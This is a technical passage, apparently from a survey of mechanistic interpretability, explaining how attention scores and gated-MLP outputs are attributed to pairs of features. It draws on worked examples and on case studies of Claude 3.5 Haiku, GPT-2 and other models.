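The third term pairs the query-side bias with key-side features. It measures a head's tendency to attend to certain features regardless of the query. In the "Sally" example, some heads have this tendency towards names.

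Each pair term $a_i c_j w_{ij}$ is also a joint effect in the strict sense, because it equals the mixed difference of the score for those two features. We don't need to choose a linearization point, because the score is bilinear in the two sets of feature activations, and the softmax that makes the attention pattern nonlinear is applied afterwards.

### From scores to attention weights

Suppose two features are active at the query position with activations $(2, 1)$, and the same two are active at a key position with activations $(1, 3)$. The pair weights are 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, and there are no bias or error terms. The score is

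$$2 \times 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.$$

A second position has key activations $(0, 3)$, so its score is 1.5. If these are the only two positions, the head puts a weight of $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5} + e^{1.5}) = 0.88$ on the first.

| Change | Score, first position | Score, rival | Weight on first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Remove the first query feature | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
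| Remove the second query feature | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Remove the second key feature at the first position only | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

The second pair contributes 1.5 of the first position's score of 3.5, but removing its query feature doesn't change the attention weight, because the competing position's score falls by the same amount. A list of pair terms for the first position would still rank this pair close behind the other one.

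The derivative of the softmax shows why. For the weight $A_k$ on position $k$ and the score $S_m$ of any position $m$,

$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial S_m} = A_k\left(\mathbb{1}[k = m] - A_m\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta A_k \approx A_k\Big(\delta S_k - \sum_m A_m\, \delta S_m\Big).$$

A small change in the scores raises the weight on a position only if it raises that position's score by more than the attention-weighted average change across positions. The approximation also fails for large changes. In the example, the slope is $0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.105$, so the predicted fall in the weight from removing the first query feature is 0.21, while the actual fall is 0.38.

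Comparing two positions directly avoids both problems, since $\log(A_k / A_m) = S_k - S_m$ holds exactly. Subtracting position $m$'s pair terms from position $k$'s gives 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, which correctly explains why the head attended more to $k$ than to $m$. But someone has to choose $m$, and a long prompt has hundreds of candidates. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter.

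Some terms in the attention score have no effect on the attention pattern. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper mainly about a measure for MLPs, sketches a way to separate them. Its dictionary describes only how far the residual stream departs from its average at each position, so the attention score splits into four parts.

| Query side | Key side | What the term captures |
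|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | The head's habits about position, such as favouring recent tokens |
| Average | Features | Tokens that attract attention whatever the query |
| Features | Average | Queries that raise all scores, usually by similar amounts |
| Features | Features | Particular pairs that match |

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so most of the third part has no effect on where the head attends. The fourth part is again a sum over pairs of features with fixed coefficients. For one head and one example text, a single pair had a far larger coefficient than any other. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the paper does not develop a finished measure for attention.

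### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution can explain any attention score in the model, and most of them have no bearing on the answer. Head loadings narrow the choice. Take a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer's SAE, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

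$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s},$$

and each term is the loading of one head. A head that attends strongly to the source can still have a loading near zero, if its OV circuit doesn't carry the source's direction into the target's.

The formula uses the target feature's decoder vector to read the target, because Kamath and colleagues regard an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring activations, with no counterpart in the model. A head may therefore get a loading for writing a direction that only resembles the target's direction.

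The formula also requires the two features to be in adjacent layers. Transcoder edges can span many layers, and the number of routes through the heads multiplies with each layer, so there are soon too many to give each its own loading. Placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer avoids this, because every edge then ends at the next layer and can pass through several heads in parallel but not in sequence.

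Kamath and colleagues tried placing the checkpoints only on the attention outputs and keeping the transcoders, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. The drawback of putting SAEs on the residual stream is that the edges go through the model's own MLPs again, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, keep the long transcoder edges and measure a head's contribution by subtraction. They compute the edge with the frozen Jacobian, compute it again with the gradient through that head blocked, and take the difference. This needs no checkpoints, but a route through two heads counts toward both heads' scores. In the earlier two-layer example, where four routes summed to a frozen Jacobian of 1.2, the first layer's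 head would score 0.7 and the second layer's 0.9. The scores rank heads sensibly, but they aren't shares of the edge, since they sum to 1.6.

### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Sally" prompt, the heads that carry the edge from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test the second of these, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

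Kamath and colleagues suspect that the test needed so many heads because when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

The first "Sally" token carries an "aunt" feature because an earlier set of heads moves information there from the word before. These heads' attention scores come mostly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. These pairs can't be the whole mechanism, because each name in a text with several titled names should attend to its own title, and the pairs don't distinguish a near title from a distant one. Kamath and colleagues leave the role of position for later work.

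Several kinds of feature pair often contribute at once. For example, if the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side features for the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features pair with one another. Pairs that cross these two groups contribute little, so the head computes the two matches separately and adds the results.

The multiple-choice prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The frozen graph has an edge from "B" in the prompt to "B" in the answer. QK attribution shows "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These pair with the query-side bias and with query features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and the question format strengthens this tendency. When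 Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into option A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. How the model works out which option is correct remains open. The graph suggests that features for 1945 combine with features for the end of the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

The frozen graphs are especially unhelpful for a third prompt, which asks for a yes or no on whether a banana is yellow. With "yellow" in the prompt, a "plausible properties" feature leads to "Yes", and with "red", a "discordant statements" feature leads to "No". Both features get their input from "banana" and general noun features, and those inputs don't explain why one feature activates instead of the other.

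The edge for "yellow" runs through one group of attention heads, the concordance heads, and the edge for "red" runs through another, the discordance heads. The pair of yellow and banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while red and banana does the reverse. Changing the query-side input to these heads from yellow to red moved their attention as expected and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head could also flip the answer. Going from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering, perhaps because several of them check different aspects of a statement.

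The same heads respond to "18+5=23?", where the "5" pairs with a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign in either case that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the one offered. They don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check, or exactly what the OV circuits turn into a judgement of correctness.

These interventions are good evidence that the pairs matter on the prompts tested. They are much weaker evidence of what a head does in general, and Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads apply only to the prompt under study.

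### The same heads on ordinary text

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, re-examined the answer-selection head with a tool that shows a head's attention across a large dataset and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In the examples they examined, including sentiment labels and dialogue, the key side had features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The features differed between kinds of text, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues lean towards explaining these cases by a single general behaviour, but say they can't state it precisely enough to test it.

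Another head does three unrelated things. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokenizer splits in two. Luger and colleagues tested the head on every year from 1000 to 1999 and found that it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They could not have found this limit from the QK attributions for a single year, which pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it and so suggest that the head handles all of these years.

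The third head attends to the odd one out. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's weights are consistent with this. Once averages are subtracted, a country's query vector has a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities is positive, so the head reverses its sign.

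The pattern was hard to see on real text. In one example, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly irrelevant "a". The strongest pair of features was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied the Zambia feature from the name of a Zambian charity onto the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the attention depends on which country is named, not only on whether it is Zambia. A map of attention weights between tokens would not have explained this, because the Zambia feature is unrelated to the word "a".

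All these studies analyze one query and one key at a time. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B, and that they would have missed such a rule.

### Position and the number of pairs

So far each pair of features has had one fixed weight. In models with rotary position embeddings, which are now common, it depends on the distance between the tokens. The model rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so the weight becomes

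$$w_{ij}(\Delta) = d_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K d_j,$$

where $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for a distance of $\Delta$ tokens. In a two-dimensional head that rotates by 0.5 radians per token, a pair with a weight of 1 at distance 0 has a weight of 0.07 at distance 3 and −0.99 at distance 6. Real heads combine many rotation speeds, some very slow, so the weights of some pairs hardly change over long distances. QK attribution still works for any two given positions, but a general table of pair weights needs an entry for each distance.

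Such a table is large because the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size and every head needs its own weights. The crosscoder paper's 1,536 features make 2.4 million pairs per head, which are easy to store. The dictionary behind HeadVis has 10 million features, which make 100 trillion pairs per head. Instead of storing every pair's weight, one can store the short vectors $W_Q d_i$ and $W_K d_j$ for each feature and take their dot product when needed.

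A single prompt produces many terms, even though only active features contribute. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature-pair terms for every pair of positions, and a 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size or add up all the terms that share a feature. Adding them up gives a much shorter list, but positive and negative terms can cancel.

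### Directions instead of dictionary features

An attention head's queries and keys typically have around a hundred dimensions, far fewer than a dictionary has features. Two methods from 2026 use this low dimensionality to explain attention scores without an SAE.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that someone suspects the head of matching, such as an item's category. They collect query vectors $q$, key vectors $k^+$ that match the query in that property, and key vectors $k^-$ that don't, and compute

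$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right].$$

If everything else about the keys is the same on average, the other contributions cancel. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that encode the property on each side, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property occupies.

They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping two items' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved much more attention from one item to the other than the same swap in a random space did. The swap did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

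A second task gave the model a description of which object was in which box, followed by a question about one of them. Some heads matched the boxes both by their order in the text, which took two or three dimensions, and by the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Swapping both sets of coordinates moved most of the attention. Lee and colleagues also split the scores into parts for order and identity, plus a remainder. The explicit remainder is useful, but if the order and identity spaces overlap, their shares of the score depend on which space is removed first.

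The method finds only what its user looks for. It also has trouble with superposition. Lee and colleagues tested it on small trained attention heads whose true structure they knew, and it found the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough dimensions for both properties.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes its directions from the head's weights. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ pairs each direction on the query side with one on the key side, so the score becomes a sum with one term per pair. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some evidence that these directions are meaningful, though there is no obvious reason why they should be. In a toy model, a few directions accounted for the attention only when the tokens contained features that the head had learned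 to match. In Pythia heads on a name-completion prompt, the attention generally became more concentrated in a few directions during training.

The method, ACC++, is the one that deals most directly with rival positions:

1. Write the stream vector at the query or key position as the sum of everything earlier heads and MLPs wrote to it.
2. Project each of these outputs onto each singular direction. Every combination is a candidate signal.
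3. Score the candidates with integrated gradients, taking the attention weight after the softmax as the target.
4. Remove the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat for the earlier heads that supplied the signals.

In the two-feature example, step 3 would assign no credit to the query feature that raised both scores equally. To handle rotary embeddings, Franco and colleagues apply the rotations to the token vectors beforehand, so each head still has a single matrix to decompose.

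An earlier version of the method scored candidates with a linear approximation of the softmax and chose directions and components separately. The table compares that version with the current one on a name-completion task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John hands a bottle to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary".

| Model | Edges per prompt, earlier version | Edges per prompt, ACC++ | Signals with an interpretable description |
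|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The last column is a lenient measure. It counts a signal if a language model, given the signal's description, accepts strongly activating texts significantly more often than random texts. The share is also lowest in the largest model, which suggests it may be low in even larger models.

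Still, the traces show things that a list of important heads would not. GPT-2 has a well-known head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence. The head responds to a signal for the second item of a pair if that name comes second in the opening clause, but to quite different signals, about parallel structure more generally, if the name comes first. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold in step 4 rests on a rule of thumb, and that the trace stops at MLPs. It can show that an MLP wrote the signal, but finding out what caused the MLP to write it would require feature-to-feature slopes.

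### Making the attention itself simpler

All these methods have to cope with dozens of heads acting on the same edge. Draye and colleagues change the model instead. They fine-tune it with a gate on every connection between two tokens, which opens with a probability that depends on the score:

$$G_{qk} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(S_{qk})\right).$$

The gate multiplies the attention weight by 0 or 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target.

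In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, well under one per query token, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing the contributions for one graph took minutes instead of hours because closed connections contribute zero.

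For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affected the keys, and features for the quoted word's punctuation affected the queries. This only partly agrees with Kamath and colleagues' results for the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Draye and colleagues see the two as agreeing. In Haiku, the important "opposite" features were on the query side, and suppressing them made the model predict synonyms of "small".

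As with pruning weights, this method explains a new model. The original GPT-2 may spread its attention over forty heads for reasons that fine-tuning removed. The gates also act after the softmax, so positions still compete for attention. A token behind a closed gate still takes up attention weight and can weaken the connections that remain open.

Replacement layers imitate the model's attention without changing the model, as transcoders do for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a wide layer with many simple heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the layer was hard to train. They had more success with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions along a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Restricting each feature to a single head typically required two to four times as many active features for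 the same accuracy. This suggests that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads, in which case explaining one head at a time would miss them.

Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain those patterns. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn query features and key features in matched pairs, where each query feature can interact only with its own partner. This would have reduced the quadratic number of query-key pairs to a single list. But with one direction per feature, the pairs didn't reproduce the patterns well, and about a thousand features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of what they did reproduce, whatever the size of the dictionary.

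*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads that learn their own attention patterns. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each writes in a single direction. The heads scored about as well as SAE features on automated tests of interpretability. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of heads that each perform one arithmetic operation.

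In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team that develops *Llamascopium*, a software library for training SAEs, combined Lorsa with transcoders into "complete replacement models", which replace all the original attention and MLP layers. By April, the public website Neuronpedia could generate graphs from such models for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Each attention node comes with its strongest pairs of query and key features, so a reader can follow an edge and see in the same graph why it exists.

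Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs all give each feature a single output direction, so a behaviour like copying, which can move almost any content, is split across many features. Lorsa's query and key sides also still have many dimensions, so they are no easier to interpret than those of an ordinary head. As with any substitute, a Lorsa head may attend to the right token for a different reason than the model does. Its QK attributions, though exact, would then explain the wrong mechanism.

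## Measuring joint effects of features and the effect of gates

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and the MLPs of most recent language models also compute products. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) lists OLMo and Llama among the models that use SwiGLU, and Gemma among those that use the closely related GeGLU. Each neuron in these gated MLPs multiplies two numbers that both depend on the same stream vector. Two upstream features can therefore have a joint effect, meaning one that isn't the sum of their separate effects, even where the neuron's activation function is linear. Thresholds also produce joint effects, in both gated and plain MLPs.

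### The Jacobian of a gated MLP

A gated MLP computes gate inputs $g = W_G x$ and values $u = W_U x$ from the stream vector $x$, and its output is

$$y = W_D\left(\phi(g) \odot u\right).$$

In SwiGLU, $\phi$ is the SiLU function, $z/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is near 0 for very negative inputs and near $z$ for large positive ones.

With an SAE on each side, write $P^G = W_G W_x^{\text{dec}}$ and $P^U = W_U W_x^{\text{dec}}$ for the effects of the input features on the gate inputs and the values, and $Q = W_y^{\text{enc}} W_D$ for the effects of the neurons on the output features. The product rule gives each neuron two terms, one through the gate and one through the value:

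$$J_{ij} = \sum_\ell Q_{i\ell} \left[ \phi'(g_\ell)\, u_\ell\, P^G_{\ell j} + \phi(g_\ell)\, P^U_{\ell j} \right].$$

Computing this takes only one more matrix product than the formula for a plain MLP. The larger difference is in the mixed second derivative for input features $j$ and $k$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}\, \partial s_{x,k}} = \sum_\ell Q_{i\ell} \left[ \phi''(g_\ell)\, u_\ell\, P^G_{\ell j} P^G_{\ell k} + \phi'(g_\ell) \left( P^G_{\ell j} P^U_{\ell k} + P^U_{\ell j} P^G_{\ell k} \right) \right].$$

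A plain MLP has only a term with $\phi''$, which is close to zero unless the neuron is near the bend in its activation function. A gated MLP also has a term with $\phi'$, and $\phi'$ is close to 1 whenever the gate is wide open. Joint effects in a gated MLP therefore don't disappear when its neurons are strongly active.

### Dividing the credit for a product

Gradients can count a product twice. For $h = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, slope times activation gives 6 for each input and 12 in total, although $h$ is only 6. Each 6 is correct for removing that input alone, which lowers $h$ from 6 to 0. The mixed difference is $6 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 6$, so all of $h$ is a joint effect, and the function doesn't determine how to divide it between $a$ and $b$.

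| Rule | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Total | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 | What would removing one input do? |
| Gradient with $b$ frozen | 6 | 0 | 6 | What did $a$ contribute, given $b$? |
| Gradient halved | 3 | 3 | 6 | How can we share out the output? |

Freezing one factor makes sense if we read the gate as determining whether a neuron is on and the value as determining what it writes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses similar labels, calling $\phi(g)$ the neuron's activation and $u$ its content. But features that act only on the frozen gate get no credit, just as features that only redirect attention get no edges in an attribution graph computed with frozen attention patterns.

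Rezaei Jafari and colleagues halve the gradient at each gated MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that the shares of credit then add up to the layer's output if we write SiLU as its input times a sigmoid and hold the sigmoid constant. Without the halving, credit doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much.

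Holding the sigmoid constant matters because the true slope of SiLU gives less tidy results. At a gate input of 1, slope times activation adds up to about 2.27 times the neuron's output. At about −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum, so the slope is 0 and the gate gets no credit.

The same problem arises in attention, where a head's output depends on queries, keys and values. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, compared splitting credit equally among the three with tracing it through the keys alone. On 100 name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the correct name was the most credited token 97% of the time with the equal split and 21% of the time with keys alone. This is good evidence against ignoring some of the factors, though it doesn't show that a third is the right share for each.

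### Normalization as division

Normalization divides the stream by a number that depends on all of its components. If the stream is $(3, 4)$ and we divide it by its length, 5, the first output is $3/5 = 0.6$.

| | Credit to the 3 | Credit to the 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient with the denominator frozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of removing each alone | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

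The full gradient's credits sum to zero because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the output. Freezing the denominator gives a sensible total and the right answer for the 3, but doesn't show that the 4 lowers the first output. Chen and colleagues also freeze the denominator, dividing every component by the standard deviation of the full stream.

A typical feature adds little to the denominator in a stream with thousands of dimensions, so freezing the denominator causes a small error for one feature and a larger one for a big group. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing denominators explain why their replacement model often gets the size of a downstream change badly wrong, even when its direction is roughly right.

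### Reading pair weights from the parameters

Without the function $\phi$, a gated MLP is bilinear, and its pair weights can be computed once for all texts. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, express each output feature as

$$s_{y,i} = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_{j,k} \beta_{ijk}\, s_{x,j}\, s_{x,k} \Big), \qquad \beta_{ijk} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_\ell Q_{i\ell} \left( P^G_{\ell j} P^U_{\ell k} + P^U_{\ell j} P^G_{\ell k} \right).$$

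Biases fit into the same formula if we add an extra input that always equals 1. When the output feature is active, its slope with respect to input feature $j$ is $2\sum_k \beta_{ijk} s_{x,k}$. The slope still changes from text to text, but the table of $\beta$ values shows which other features change it and by how much. With 32 active input features, only 528 weights affect an output feature on a given token, including each input feature's weight with itself.

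Their main example comes from a six-layer model they trained on simple stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Its strongest weights link features for words like "not" with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Both kinds of feature have negligible weights with themselves, so neither has much effect on the output feature alone, and together they act like a logical AND.

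The weights for one output feature form a symmetric matrix, and its eigenvectors turn the pairs into a sum of squares. For a single product, this is the identity

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a - b)^2.$$

The two squares cancel if only $a$ is present, but the positive square is larger if both are present. The negation feature has the same structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The two corresponding directions alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active.

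Pearce and colleagues chose that example by hand, but they also tested output features more widely in three bilinear models. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75. The researchers warn that an eigenvector may still mix several concepts, partly because eigenvectors must be perpendicular.

The main obstacle is that few models have bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models perform as well as SwiGLU models when trained for the same time, and marginally worse when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new activation function to close such gaps while keeping the weights readable. But as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, deployed models still use gates with a nonlinear $\phi$, for which no exact table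 of pair weights exists.

An approximate alternative is to look for overlap in an existing model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into components and estimates how strongly two components interact through the same MLP neurons, relative to each component's interaction with itself. Quite a few pairs score highly, but many of these pairs belong to the same larger component or include one of a small group of components that interact with nearly all the others. The scores don't measure how much an interaction affects the model's output.

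*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) puts the pair terms in the dictionary instead. Its decoder adds a vector for each product of two or three feature activations, so "star" and "coffee" features can combine into a "Starbucks" direction that neither has alone. It reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs, and simple classifiers that read its features scored about 8% better on average. The product terms describe how features combine to reconstruct one activation vector, not how they jointly affect anything downstream.

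### Thresholds and the sum 36 + 59

Thresholds can make a feature behave like an AND even when its inputs only add, as in the earlier example of $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". One path in the graph estimates the approximate size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

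If the two digit features each have an edge of 1 into "_6 + _9" and its threshold is 1.5, "_6 + _9" is on only when both digit features are present, which gives it a pre-activation of 2.

Why does the model need this intermediate feature at all? Suppose a feature adds its inputs and then applies a threshold. Its pre-activation for the sum $x + y$ has the form $h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y)$, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

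If a feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each addend, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A general "sum is 5" feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those inputs must exceed the threshold. At least one of the other two must then exceed it too, and the feature will wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A set of lookup features such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" avoids the constraint, because a later feature can add up their activations.

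They attribute the lookup features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. But this argument doesn't hold for gated neurons. For whole numbers, $0.5 - (x + y - 5)^2$ is positive only when $x + y = 5$, and a bilinear layer can compute this expression in one step from inputs proportional to $x$ and $y$. So in a model with gated MLPs, a lookup feature could be a step that only the transcoder needs.

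To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the "_6" features also suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, with the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "_9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the model does not seem to simply add the remaining digit to itself. Suppressing the approximate-size features of the two inputs disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

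These results support the separation into two paths, but they are weak evidence for the AND. Changing an input from 1 to −1 lowers the pre-activation from 2 to 0, which would switch off even a feature with no threshold. The run on all 10,000 sums is better evidence because it shows directly which combinations activate each feature. Ameisen and colleagues also used it to correct mistakes they had made from ordinary text examples alone, such as taking a "_6 + _9" feature for a general feature for sums ending in 5.

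### Features that other features switch off

A feature that is off has no node in an attribution graph, even if the model gave its answer because the feature was off. For example, known names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. Suppose a question contributes 3 to the pre-activation of one of these features, a known name contributes −4, and the threshold is 0.

| Active inputs | Pre-activation | Activation |
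|---|---|---|
| Question and known name | −1 | 0 |
| Question only | 3 | 3 |
| Known name only | −4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The mixed difference is $0 - 3 - 0 + 0 = -3$. To explain why a model invented an answer about someone it doesn't know, one would need to find what switched this feature off.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding such features, without knowing in advance which ones matter, by removing active features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from coming on. Within a frozen graph, researchers can check a direct effect without running the model again, by subtracting a suppressor's edge from the inactive feature's pre-activation and seeing whether the feature would cross its threshold. Doing this for tens of millions of inactive features still takes a lot of compute.

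Such a search would also miss backup suppressors. If two known names each contributed −4, removing one would raise the pre-activation only from −5 to −1, and the feature would stay off. The search would have to remove both to reveal the suppression.

### An interaction score for MLP neurons

For a plain MLP, *Interactions between crosscoder features* scores interactions neuron by neuron. On each token, it finds the dominant feature $i$ at neuron $k$, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Every other feature $j$ then gets the score

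$$I_k(i, j) = \frac{\|w^{\text{out}}_k\|}{N} \left| u_j\, w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot d_j \right|,$$

where $u_j$ is the feature's activation, $d_j$ its decoder vector, and $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ the neuron's input and output weights. Dividing by $N$, the average size of the stream, makes layers comparable.

The score measures how much feature $j$ adds to a neuron that another feature dominates, which isn't the same as a joint effect. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron with no bias. The output is 5, and the mixed difference is $5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$. With a bias of −4, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the mixed difference is 1. Without the scaling factor, the score is 2 in both cases. For ReLU neurons, the score is best read as an upper limit on the joint effect, because adding 2 to a ReLU's input can never raise its output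 by more than 2.

In an ordinary crosscoder, one broad feature for conflict and plot twists appeared in all eight of the highest-ranked pairs, which suggests that high scores often reflect a feature with large contributions everywhere.

The score also takes little enough compute to use in training. The paper's penalty is the average size of all non-dominant contributions, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The main experiments use a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 features.

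| Crosscoder | Dominant feature's share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30% | – |
| Moderate penalty | 60% | almost none |
| $\lambda = 1000$ | 80% | 20% |
| $\lambda = 2000$ | 92% | 25% |

The shares are averages over neurons, layers and tokens, with contributions measured by absolute size. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In automated tests, the features were also about as interpretable as before.

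To test whether the dominant features accounted for most of the performance, the experimenters deleted all the other contributions at each neuron. In the second layer, a crosscoder with $\lambda = 200$ kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. However, different neurons can have different dominant features, so the layer as a whole may still use many features on a token. Stronger penalties also damage the full reconstruction. At $\lambda = 1000$, it recovered half as much performance in this layer as it did without the penalty.

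A penalty can't remove joint effects that a network depends on. The paper shows this with a small transformer for modular addition, in which every neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%.

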